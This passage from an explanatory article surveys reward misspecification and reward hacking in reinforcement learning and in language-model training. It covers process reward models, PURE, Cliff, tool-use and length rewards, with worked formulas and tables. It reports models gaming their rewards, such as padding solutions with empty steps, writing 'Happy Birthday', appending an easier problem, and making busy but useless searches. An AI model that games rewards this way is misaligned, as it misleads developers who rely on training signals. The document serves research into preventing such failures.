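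Pan and colleagues chose the faults deliberately, so five failures out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real rewards fail. Some of their true rewards are also debatable. In the glucose simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk by giving more insulin, which counts as a failure only for a patient who cares most about cost. Training time, another measure of capability, also matters. In Riverraid, longer training under the reward that underweighted smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

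Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reran three of these simulations and also found large losses in true reward. In traffic, a policy that imitates human drivers scored −2,280, while an agent trained only to maximise average speed scored −57,380. They didn't vary the size of the agent, so they didn't test for the abrupt drop.

### Do stronger language models exploit rewards more?

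Researchers have since looked for a similar pattern in language models, with mixed results. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, in its test environment, reward hacking appeared only in models above a certain size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, the same model after further reinforcement learning. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such tests, DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%.

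*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend in long programming tasks. Nearly all models passed the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on hidden tests of the same software. The gap was smaller for stronger models but never disappeared. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that more capable reasoning models from Anthropic hacked less, while OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more on ambiguous problems. *EvilGenie* also leaves open the possibility that hacking has only moved to harder tasks. Because these models differ in training and prompting as well as ability, *EvalSafetyGap* does not infer any general effect of scale.

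A short test can also miss reward hacking. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with the solution hidden somewhere they could find it. Models often needed several games to discover the hack, and once they had used it, they almost always used it again. A one-game test would have missed many of these cases. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), some models stopped hacking partway through training and later started again. They started again sooner when the researchers limited how many correct solutions the model could learn from at each step. A designer who checked while the model wasn't hacking would have approved the reward too soon.

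### Can any proxy be safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that, if an agent could follow any policy, almost no proxy reward stays safe however capable the agent becomes. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Over the set of all policies, including partly random ones, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Potential-based shaping falls under the first exception.

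Their example is a robot that cleans three rooms. The owner cares about the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either always cleans a room or never does, the proxy turns out to be safe. It sometimes ranks one policy above another that is equally good, but never above a better one. Partly random policies change this:

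| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic, on half of all days | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean only the kitchen, every day | 0 | 1 |

The proxy gives the first policy a higher score, although the second does twice as much good. The general proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If the weights in two rewards make them rank any policies differently, some small shift from one behaviour to another raises one sum and lowers the other. Random policies allow shifts as small as necessary.

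The theorem shows that a bad pair of policies exists, but it doesn't measure the harm or show that training will move from the better policy to the worse one. Suppose the proxy gives 0.99 for cleaning the kitchen instead of 0. Cleaning only the attic on 99.5% of days, and nothing on the rest, then earns 0.995, which is more than the 0.99 for cleaning only the kitchen every day. The definition therefore counts this proxy as hackable, just like the one that ignores the kitchen, even though a robot that chose the attic policy would lose only 0.005 of the true reward.

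The result still holds for the set of policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy. It doesn't extend to finite lists of policies, because there are always useful proxies that are unhackable on such a list. But a designer who has trained ten agents has only checked the reward on those ten, and a reward that ranks them all correctly may still misrank an eleventh.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

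If designers can't write a perfect reward, an agent could treat the reward they did write as a clue to what they meant. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that a designer picks a reward because it produces good behaviour in the training environment. In their model, the probability that someone who wants w* writes the reward w is proportional to

exp(β × the true return, under w*, of the behaviour that w produces in training)

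where a higher β means a more competent designer. The robot works backwards from the written reward to a range of possible goals.

Suppose a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target, with a small bonus for dirt paths and a penalty for grass. The training map has no lava, so the designer doesn't mention it. A lava reward of −10, 0 or +10 would have led to the same behaviour on that map, so the robot has no evidence about which one the designer wants. If it meets lava on a new map, it plans for the worst of these possibilities and goes around. A robot that took the written reward literally would treat lava as worth 0 and might drive straight through.

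In simulated grids where lava covered 5% of the test map, robots that used this method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. This held even when the robots had no lava sensor and had to work from raw observations. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that could label terrain only as dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target. The robots using the new method did worse because they had to infer the designer's goal from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels instead of the raw observations, which is harder.

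This caution has drawbacks. The robot avoids anything unfamiliar, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note would include a giant pot of gold. It also has to solve a planning problem for many possible rewards, which is slow in a complex environment. The true goal must be close to one of the possibilities it considers, and the designer's reward must work in training. At least 11 of the 30 designers in the hungry-agent study wrote rewards that worked in easy layouts but failed in hard ones, so they met this last condition. Another five wrote rewards that failed even in the easy layouts, and a robot would infer the wrong goal from them.

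Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) used the same idea to make reward design easier in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. People wrote a separate reward for each environment, and a program inferred one goal that explained them all. In two user studies, this took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward to cover all the environments. It also reduced the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible behaviour in new environments by 69.8%. However, the participants were matching behaviour that the researchers had shown them, which is easier than working out what they themselves wanted. The advantage largely disappeared when every environment contained all the relevant features.

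Another follow-up, *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), presents a method that searches for environments likely to expose a mistake in the reward, so that the designer can correct it before the agent meets them. One useful test was a road with only two other cars, which looked easy but made the self-driving car crash. The study used simulated designers, so it doesn't show how well people would respond to such cases.

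### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another defence is to keep the flawed reward but limit how far the agent can move from behaviour that people already trust, as AlphaStar did by penalising departures from human play. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that this can help because designers choose a proxy that correlates with the true reward under ordinary behaviour. When people drive normally, for example, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys. The correlation no longer holds when the agent does things that were rare before, such as stopping indefinitely on a side road.

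They measure the departure by comparing how much time the two policies spend in each situation. If the new policy spends a share q of its time in a situation and the trusted one spends a share b, the chi-squared divergence is

χ² = (the sum of q²/b over all situations) − 1

If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the trusted policy, their theorem guarantees that the true reward has improved whenever

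gain in proxy reward > √((1 − r²) × χ²)

with the gain measured in standard deviations of the proxy reward under the trusted policy. Suppose r = 0.8 and trusted drivers spend 0.1% of their time stopped on the side road. A policy that raises this to 0.2% needs a proxy gain of only 0.02 to be sure of an improvement. One that raises it to 10% needs a gain of 1.88. The agent therefore trains on the proxy reward minus a penalty that grows with √χ².

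Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in three of the simulations from Pan and colleagues, although in the glucose task they made health the true reward and gave the proxy too much concern for cost. The table gives the true reward, where higher (less negative) is better:

| Simulation | Trusted policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Proxy with the limit | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
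| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 | −43,400 |

In all three tasks, the limit turned a large loss into an improvement on the trusted policy. It mattered that the limit applied to where the agent spent its time. The more common method, which limits only how much the agent's choice of action differs from the trusted policy's at each step, gave no meaningful improvement in the pandemic and glucose tasks. Giving slightly less insulin at every step is a small change by that measure, but over time it can take a patient far outside the healthy range.

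The designer needs a decent policy to start from, and a second network has to learn to tell the two policies' behaviour apart during training. The designer also has to choose the penalty's strength. The table shows results for the best of several strengths, judged by the true reward, which a designer who needs a proxy usually can't measure. The theorem suggests a strength, but calculating it requires r, which also depends on the true reward.

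The limit also rules out good strategies that are very different from the trusted one. In traffic and glucose control, the agent achieved about 85% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward, but only 11% in the pandemic task.

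## Do rewards for each reasoning step help language models?

With an outcome reward, a language model that makes one slip in the last line of a long calculation gets the same reward as a model that writes nonsense. A reward for each step could distinguish the two, much as the rewards for grasping and lifting guided the robot arm toward stacking a brick. Early attempts mostly taught language models to write more steps. Later methods have raised accuracy, usually by a few percentage points and usually with some check on the final answer.

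### How a solution becomes a series of scores

Before scoring the steps, a program has to find them. It may split the solution at line breaks, or the developer may first train the model to put each step between tags. Suppose three pens cost £2, and the question is how much 12 pens cost. A wrong solution might receive these scores:

| Step | Outcome reward | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 12 pens make 4 groups of three | None | 0.97 |
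| 4 groups cost 4 × 2 = £6 | None | 0.05 |
| The answer is £6 | 0 | 0.04 |

The outcome reward comes from comparing £6 with the known answer. The process reward model is a second network that takes the question and the solution so far as input and estimates whether the reasoning is correct.

That network needs labelled steps to learn from. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) point out in *ScalePRM* that the most widely used dataset, PRM800K, took 800,000 human labels to cover 12,000 problems. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a cheaper method. Another model completes the solution eight times from each step, and the step counts as correct if any attempt reaches the known answer. This method can label wrong steps as correct. If the other model can recover from a mistake one time in five, the chance that at least one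 of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%, and the mistake then counts as a correct step. A pointless step will usually count as correct too, because it doesn't prevent a right answer.

Process reward models are good at choosing between finished solutions. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested one on 1,024 attempts at each question in MATH, a set of competition problems. Picking the attempt with the best step scores gave the right answer 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for picking the most common answer and 42.4% for a single attempt. But the model that wrote those attempts wasn't learning from the scores, so it couldn't change what it wrote to raise them, as a model in training can.

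### Why adding up the scores rewards padding

Gao and colleagues first gave each solution a reward equal to the sum of its step scores, each between 0 and 1, plus 5 if the answer was correct. A correct five-step solution with scores of 0.9 earns 4.5 + 5 = 9.5, but a wrong solution with 20 plausible steps that score 0.6 each earns 12.

During training, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to pad its solutions. Asked to find the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored 0.98 and 0.96 although they contained no mathematics. Later steps were single words, and one was an emoji that scored 0.20. The whole solution earned 146.42, about 29 times the reward for a right answer.

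| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Correct answer and a network's estimate of correctness | 30.57% |
| Correct answer and summed step scores | 11.16% |
| Correct answer and step scores with Clip | 30.30% |
| Correct answer and step scores with Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answer and step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

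The figure for summed scores comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because the model got much worse after that. The network's estimate of correctness added nothing, probably because the training program could already check the answer exactly. Penalizing each step, or dividing the scores by the number of steps, didn't reliably solve the problem. In tests on artificially padded solutions, the padded version could still score higher than the original under either method.

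Clip and Delta are the two repairs that Gao and colleagues proposed. If cₖ is the score of step k, Clip replaces it with

min(cₖ − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. With η = 0.8, a step that scores 0.95 earns 0 and a step that scores 0.6 loses 0.2. Extra steps can no longer earn anything, but bad ones still cost something.

Delta rewards each step with the difference between its score and the next one's:

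cₖ − cₖ₊₁

The last step earns no process reward, and the step before it keeps its whole score. For a solution with three scored steps and a final one, the total is

(c₁ − c₂) + (c₂ − c₃) + c₃ = c₁

Repeating a step adds terms that cancel:

| Solution | Scores before the final step | Plain sum | Delta rewards | Delta total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.9 |
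| Second step written three times | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 | 3.9 | 0.1, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.9 |

The terms cancel as they do in potential-based shaping, but Delta doesn't have the same guarantee. Adding up the rewards from step k onward leaves cₖ, so the learning algorithm still credits every step except the last with its own score. In effect, Delta uses a discount factor of 0 for the step scores and 1 for the final answer. If two possible next steps are equally likely to lead to the right answer, but the process reward model scores one 0.9 and the other 0.5, Delta favours the first by 0.4. Potential-based shaping would favour neither once later rewards are counted. Errors in the scores can therefore still change which solution is best under Delta.

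Delta also leaves a small incentive to keep writing, because the last step of a solution gets no credit for its score. Adding Clip removes this incentive, since no clipped score is above zero.

These repairs made step scores safe to use, but the scores improved accuracy only slightly. On six models, Gao and colleagues compared training that used both Clip and Delta with training that used only the reward for correct answers. When the models always chose their most likely next token, accuracy on MATH changed by between -0.42 and +0.86 points. When they sampled tokens at random, it rose by between 0.4 and 1.8 points.

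### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without them

In January 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its forerunner, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned from fixed rules that rewarded correct answers and the right format. The developers had tried process reward models early in the project and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the project, lists their reasons: it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. They also wrote that using a model to give process rewards "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that the reward model would need retraining.

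The simple rules worked well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on the hardest MATH problems rose from about 55% to 90% during training, and that the model solved 77.9% of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition. When the developers used a trained reward model to reward helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming problems fell.

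*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) found the same pattern with process rewards. Its process reward model had learned from 10,000 attempts at a task. As the agent's training continued, the process reward kept rising, but the success rate peaked and then fell. One likely cause is that the agent's behaviour moves away from the attempts the reward model learned from, so the model's scores become less reliable. Retraining the reward model is therefore important, but it adds to the cost.

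### Judging a solution by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues thought the main fault lay in the addition. When people use step scores to choose between finished solutions, they often rate each solution by its lowest score, since one wrong step can ruin the answer. Their method, PURE, trains the model on the same measure. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst score as its return, and later steps receive 0. Their process reward model can give negative scores, so a faulty solution might look like this:

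| Step | Score | Return with a sum | Return with PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the problem | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Make a plan | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Calculate wrongly | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| State the answer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Summing the step rewards encourages the model to restate problems and make plans, even in a solution that fails. PURE uses the minimum step reward instead, which discourages everything that led to the mistake. Padding a solution no longer helps, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

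Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 problems. In the combined version, the model received step scores on every problem and a reward for correct answers on only a tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Correct answers only | Step scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
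| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Training with step scores also took about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. With summed scores, training collapsed at update 25, even when the model also received rewards for correct answers. By update 80, average accuracy was around 30%, well below where it started.

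The 53.3% is less impressive than it looks. One benchmark, AMC23, accounts for 4.5 points of the 5-point gain over rewarding only correct answers, and a single extra correct answer there adds 2.5 points to the score. The researchers also reported the best version saved during each run, which favours methods whose accuracy swings widely. The gains for the other two models, 3.8 and 2.7 points, are probably a better guide.

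PURE didn't end reward hacking. Cheng and colleagues describe three exploits that they saw during their experiments:

| What the model wrote | Why it earned a high reward | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary thinking, but no solution | Thinking steps scored higher than attempts to solve the problem, and the sum widened the gap | Use the worst score instead of the sum |
| One enormous step | The formula for comparing solutions penalised those with more steps | Make the comparison token by token |
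| Nothing, or a phrase such as "Happy Birthday" | The process reward model reads from left to right, so it scored the words without knowing that no solution would follow | Check the final answer on some problems |

The last exploit eventually appeared in every experiment that used step scores alone. In one run, it began at update 270, after which the step scores rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) later found the same problem. A process reward model trained on human labels led to empty or nonsensical responses. One trained without human labels led to single-step responses, but much later in training.

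Checking answers has limits too. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the step scores in the combined version, training ran normally until update 361. The model then began producing long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the correct answer, so they passed the answer check. Training collapsed within five updates. Withholding reward from solutions that a program flagged as repetitive helped little, because the model produced other kinds of repetition that the program missed.

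### Too many steps, or only one

Rahman and colleagues built a process reward model that writes a critique of each step before judging it, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. They trained it without known answers. A model with 32 billion parameters checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided whether each step was correct. They then tried several ways of turning the verdicts into a reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One was

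reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × (1 if the overall verdict is "correct", otherwise 0)

Using the fraction of correct steps caps the reward at 1, but adding easy steps still raises the fraction. A failed solution with 3 wrong steps out of 19 earns a reward of 0.34. If the model splits the easy parts to reach 39 steps, with the same 3 wrong, it earns 0.37. This small difference matters because of how the learning algorithm, GRPO, uses rewards. It samples a group of solutions to the same problem, compares each reward with the group's average and divides by the spread. If every solution in the group fails, their rewards differ only because of the fraction of correct steps. During training, the model's solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39 as it broke simple additions into several steps each.

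Another rule had the opposite effect. Each correct step earned 1/K and each incorrect step lost 1/K, where K is the number of steps in the solution. A fully correct solution therefore totals 1 however many steps it has. But the algorithm subtracts the average reward per step, taken over the whole group, before it adds up the steps. Suppose 15 solutions have ten correct steps each, and a sixteenth puts everything into one correct step. The average is about 0.106:

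ten steps: 10 × (0.1 − 0.106) = −0.06

one step: 1 − 0.106 = 0.894

Without a penalty to prevent it, the model learned to pack its whole solution into a single step.

In another exploit, the model attempted the problem, then added a different problem that it could solve, and the reward model scored the second one. The reward reached its maximum while accuracy on the tests fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it.

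With that rule in place, the model averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when it trained on known answers and 34.5% before reinforcement learning. However, the reward in the 47.4% run was only the judge's verdict on the whole solution, so the result supports using a judge that examines each step but not rewarding the model for each step. The judge had 14 billion parameters, twice as many as the model in training, so some of the gain may come from the judge's greater knowledge.

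The better evidence for step rewards comes from a rule called Selective Advantage, which does not penalize correct steps in failed solutions or reward incorrect steps in successful ones. Training with this rule reached 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.13% for rewards based only on the overall verdict and 38% for rewards based on known answers. Without a penalty on the number of steps, the rule also led to increasingly long solutions. The judge missed most of the errors in them, which left the rule little to correct.

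### Rewarding progress up to the first mistake

Checking only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as good reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that this is why some models guess an answer to a science question and then test it, instead of deriving it. The paper did not test this conjecture by training a model.

Mathematical proofs are harder to reward because there may be no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek returned to judging the reasoning itself. It trained a verifier to find faults in proofs and added a second check on whether those faults were real. As the model wrote better proofs, DeepSeek used more computing power to label the difficult ones and retrained the verifier. The need for retraining had been an objection to process rewards in DeepSeek's earlier project, but it accepted that need here. It rewarded the quality of the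 proof rather than each step.

In *Cliff*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced the judge's task to finding the first mistake. They argue that scoring later steps adds little, because those steps build on an error. A teacher model first solves the problem. If its answer is right, it compares each of the student's solutions with its own and marks the first wrong sentence. If its answer is wrong, the student trains on the ordinary answer check for that problem.

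The method changes the advantage, the number that sets how strongly training makes a piece of text more likely (if positive) or less likely (if negative). Suppose half the solutions in a group are correct, all are equally long, and the wrong ones go wrong halfway through:

| Text | Ordinary GRPO | Cliff, λ = 0 | Cliff, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Wrong solutions, before the mistake | −1 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
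| Wrong solutions, from the mistake onward | −1 | −1.25 | −1.5 |

The setting λ determines how much credit the correct opening of a failed solution gets. With λ = 1, it gets as much per token as a correct solution, so the student can gain by writing a long, safe opening and putting off the difficult part. In a test with one student model, λ = 1 gave an average length of 1,959 tokens and 63.98% accuracy on mathematics, compared with 1,506 tokens and 65.66% for λ = 0, and 1,279 tokens and 61.68% for ordinary GRPO. Han and colleagues therefore used λ = 0, which mostly spares the correct opening of a failed solution from the penalty but gives it no bonus.

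They also treat any solution that reaches the length limit as wrong from its first token. Otherwise, a student could avoid mistakes by never finishing.

Cliff improved on ordinary GRPO by about 7% on average across two student models, three teachers, and tests in mathematics and programming. Part of that gain could come from having a teacher at all, so Han and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's verdict for the whole solution. Compared with that whole-solution training, locating the mistake added 1.0 to 3.4 points in mathematics and at most 1.2 points in programming, including one case with no gain.

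The teachers didn't need to be precise. With a correct solution for reference, the two weaker teachers picked a sentence that was, on average, more than three sentences away from the one human annotators chose. The checks on the teacher's own answers mattered more. Without them, students with a weaker teacher scored about two points lower, and in two of the four cases they scored below ordinary GRPO.

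### Results at the end of 2026

Han and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding correct final answers is still the standard way to train language models to reason. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates process reward models as better at guiding a search among possible solutions, but easier to exploit through length.

*ProcessThinker* (2026) derives its step scores from known answers, much as Gao and colleagues did. It trains models to answer questions about videos, and scores each step by how often the model reaches the right answer from there. With this reward alone, accuracy averaged 59.72% on four benchmarks, but adding a reward for the final answer lowered it to 57.91%. This is the opposite of PURE's result, perhaps because these step scores already depend on correct answers. The method still needed a capped bonus for using more steps, and a penalty for solutions with too few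 steps or shallow steps.

The experiments with Delta, PURE, ScalePRM and Cliff all used models with at most 7 billion parameters, mostly on problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters. A larger model finds correct solutions more often by itself, so step rewards have less to add, but it may also be better at finding flaws in the scores. The small experiments can't show whether DeepSeek was wrong to leave step rewards out.

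## What happens when language models are rewarded for tool use, brevity or style?

Step scores measure whether a model's reasoning is correct. Developers also reward habits that are only weakly related to correctness, such as calling a tool, keeping an answer short or adopting a playful tone. Some of these rewards are meant only to guide learning. For example, a reward for running code can help a model learn a skill it needs to find right answers. Others, such as a reward for brevity, are meant to change which policy is best.

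A reward for correct answers leaves much of a model's behaviour unspecified. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes two search agents with the same accuracy. One looks up each question and answers from what it finds, while the other ignores its search tool and answers from memory. The second agent will fail when it hasn't memorised the answer, but this can't be seen from its accuracy score. In the experiment with irrelevant cues, rewarding only correct answers also didn't prevent the opposite fault, needless searching.

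### Getting a model to use a tool

In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, Qin, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained language models to solve competition mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. Without a reward for using the interpreter, a 32-billion-parameter model soon stopped writing code. Its early programs failed because they lacked imports, used undefined variables, had the wrong indentation or didn't print the result. Reasoning in plain text avoided these errors, so the model went back to it and never learned to code well enough to benefit. AlphaStar's designers had the same problem with aircraft, because an agent had to get through a spell of using them poorly before it became skilled with them.

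The researchers therefore trained on the sum

R = outcome + μ × min(1, 0.1 × n) + format

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, n is the number of valid tool calls, and the format term is 0.1 for a correct layout. When μ stayed at 1, the model learned to use the interpreter but then made more and more calls. Long attempts filled its context (the limited amount of text it can work with), leaving no room to submit an answer, so its accuracy fell.

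Even with the tool reward capped, a model can earn a higher average reward by making extra calls that lower its accuracy. The cap does ensure that every right answer in the correct layout scores higher than every wrong one, since a wrong answer with ten calls earns −1 + 1 + 0.1 = 0.1 and a right answer with no calls earns 1.1. But the model adopts a habit of making few or many calls before it knows whether an attempt will succeed. Going from two calls to ten adds 0.8, and a right answer earns only 2 more than a wrong one, so the extra calls raise the average reward even if they lower the chance of success by almost 40 percentage points.

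Qin and colleagues solved this by fading the reward over the first 200 training steps:

μ = (1 + cos(πt / 200)) / 2

Here t is the training step. The incentive to sacrifice accuracy shrinks along with μ:

| Training step | μ | Reward for eight extra calls | Loss of accuracy it can offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 40 points |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 20 points |
| 150 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 6 points |
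| 200 onward | 0 | 0 | None |

The full method also trains the model again on its own successful attempts. Qin and colleagues tested this replay with and without the faded tool reward, using two models, two context lengths and problems from two years of the AIME competition. Adding the tool reward raised accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 0.5 to 5.0 points.

Results were more mixed for agents that did simulated housework or shopped in a simulated online store. The reward helped models with 1.5 billion parameters in every comparison, but it lowered the success rate of 7-billion-parameter models in two of four comparisons, from 90.6% to 85.2% and from 87.5% to 83.8%. The first drop may not be real, because the 90.6% and the six underlying task scores are identical to figures in the same table for a smaller model trained with a different algorithm, which suggests a copying error.

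A model can continue a behavior after the reward for it ends. Search agents trained with this method made about 14 calls per question. They did better than Search-R1, an earlier search agent, on questions that combine several facts, but worse on two of the three sets of questions that need only one. Their search index was slightly less accurate, which may explain some of the weaker results.

### When good habits earn more than right answers

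Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter search agent to answer factual questions. The reward for correctness was F1, which measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the reference answer. If the reference is "Marie Curie", the answer "Curie" scores 0.67.

With F1 as its only reward, the agent made many redundant searches and training collapsed. Verma stopped the run at about step 600. The suggested explanation is that the answers in a GRPO group eventually all score the same on a single reward, while their scores on other rewards may still differ.

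An earlier version had added four such rewards and penalties:

R = F1 + w₁(grounding) − w₂(searches) − w₃(repeated searches) − w₄(malformed calls)

Grounding measures how much of the answer comes from the passages the agent retrieved. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding to about 88%. But the share of held-out questions the agent answered exactly right had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%.

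Verma says the agent had learned to look busy, but by then it was making only about one search per question. That fits the penalties, because an agent that searches once and copies its answer from the result receives only a small penalty for searching and still gets the grounding reward, even if the result doesn't contain the right answer.

At step 1,302, the outputs became extremely long and training collapsed. Verma suspected the length limit and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

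### Rewarding habits only when the answer is right

Changing the weights would have changed how much a wrong answer could earn for good behaviour, but as long as the rewards stayed worth having, it would still have earned something. Verma instead multiplied the four extra terms by a gate that depends on correctness:

R = F1 + g × (extras), where g = F1 / (1 + e^(−F1))

The gate g is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Suppose an agent can earn 0.6 from the extras by behaving well:

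| Answer | F1 | Extras | Plain sum | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with good behaviour | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Half right, without it | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right, without it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, with good behaviour | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.44 |

The plain sum ranks a wrong answer above a half-right one, and the gate reverses that order. Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped. In a comparison run without the gate, the agent kept training but did worse.

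One of Verma's reasons for preferring a smooth curve to a switch between 0 and 1 is doubtful. Verma argues that the curve keeps the reward differentiable, but the standard training method never differentiates the reward. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method instead multiplies the reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's own output. A simpler advantage of the smooth gate is that a partly right answer earns some credit for good behaviour.

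The gate also doesn't fully protect accuracy. In the example, an agent that behaves well and is right 75% of the time averages a reward of 0.75 × 1.44 = 1.08, while one that ignores the extras and is always right averages 1. The less accurate agent gets the higher reward whenever its accuracy is above about 70%, so the designer still has to choose the weights carefully.

Applying the penalties only when the agent succeeds creates another problem, because an agent that makes 20 pointless searches before a wrong answer loses nothing for them. Verma's later advice for agents that use websites avoids some of this by penalizing malformed calls, unsafe actions and repeated actions whether or not the agent succeeds. Under that advice, the agent still earns rewards for efficiency only when it succeeds.

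The evidence for the gate is thin. Verma worked with one or a few graphics processors, and each result appears to come from a single run. The experiments that would show which extras mattered are also incomplete. The run without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618. Verma paused the run without the search penalty at about step 250 and had not started the run without the penalty for repeats.

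Some of the agent's largest gains came from changes outside the reward. Multi-step questions often need two or three searches, but a limit on turns stopped the agent before it could finish. When Verma raised the limit to four turns, accuracy on these questions rose by about 15 percentage points. A designer who blamed the low score on a lack of skill might have added another shaping reward instead.

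### A coding agent with almost no successes

A correctness gate works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Verma's 14-billion-parameter coding agent rarely managed to repair the real GitHub bugs it was given. Its task reward was 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise. In the first run, its outputs shrank to about four tokens within roughly 30 training steps.

Later versions added rewards for activity, including longer outputs, more commands and changes to the code. The last version, which also had several changes to the learning algorithm, trained stably for 146 steps. But the agent still didn't solve meaningfully more bugs, a failure Verma calls "looking busy".

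Only about 5% of attempts passed any test. If the algorithm compares eight attempts at each bug, and every attempt has the same 5% chance, all eight fail in

0.95⁸ ≈ 66%

of groups. The share is higher if the successes are concentrated on a few easy bugs. In all these groups the task reward is the same for every attempt, so the agent learns only from differences in activity. Standard GRPO's division by the spread can then turn a tiny difference in activity into a full-sized update.

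A gate would have removed the reward for useless activity but left the agent with nothing to learn from in most groups. Verma instead recommends rewarding progress that a program can verify. For example, an agent filling in a web form should earn a reward when the fields contain the right values, not when it clicks on them. Designers can also soften the gate early in training or first teach the model from worked examples.

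The activity rewards were probably only one cause of the failure. Verma also blames how rarely the agent succeeded, a training set of only about 280 bugs, and a model too weak to reason about whole projects. The project eventually switched from reinforcement learning to distillation, in which the agent learns to match a stronger model's choices token by token.

### Rewarding shorter answers

Long answers cost more to generate and take longer to read. A developer who wants shorter ones can use a reward such as

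R = c × (1 − 0.2 × L / 8,000)

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and L is the length in tokens, up to a limit of 8,000. A right answer earns 0.95 if it takes 2,000 tokens and 0.85 if it takes 6,000. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so this formula has a correctness gate built in.

The gate matters most on hard questions. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem if it reasons for 6,000 tokens and no chance if it answers at once. With the gate, the long attempt earns an average of 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085, so it is worth making. If the developer instead subtracts the length penalty from every answer, the average is 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05, and the model does better by giving up immediately, as the wolf did when it ran into the rock.

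Even with the gate, the model should sometimes give up accuracy for speed. If it is right 50% of the time after 6,000 tokens and 46% of the time after 500, the long attempts earn 0.425 on average and the short ones 0.454. The developer intends this tradeoff and controls how much accuracy is worth giving up by choosing the 0.2.

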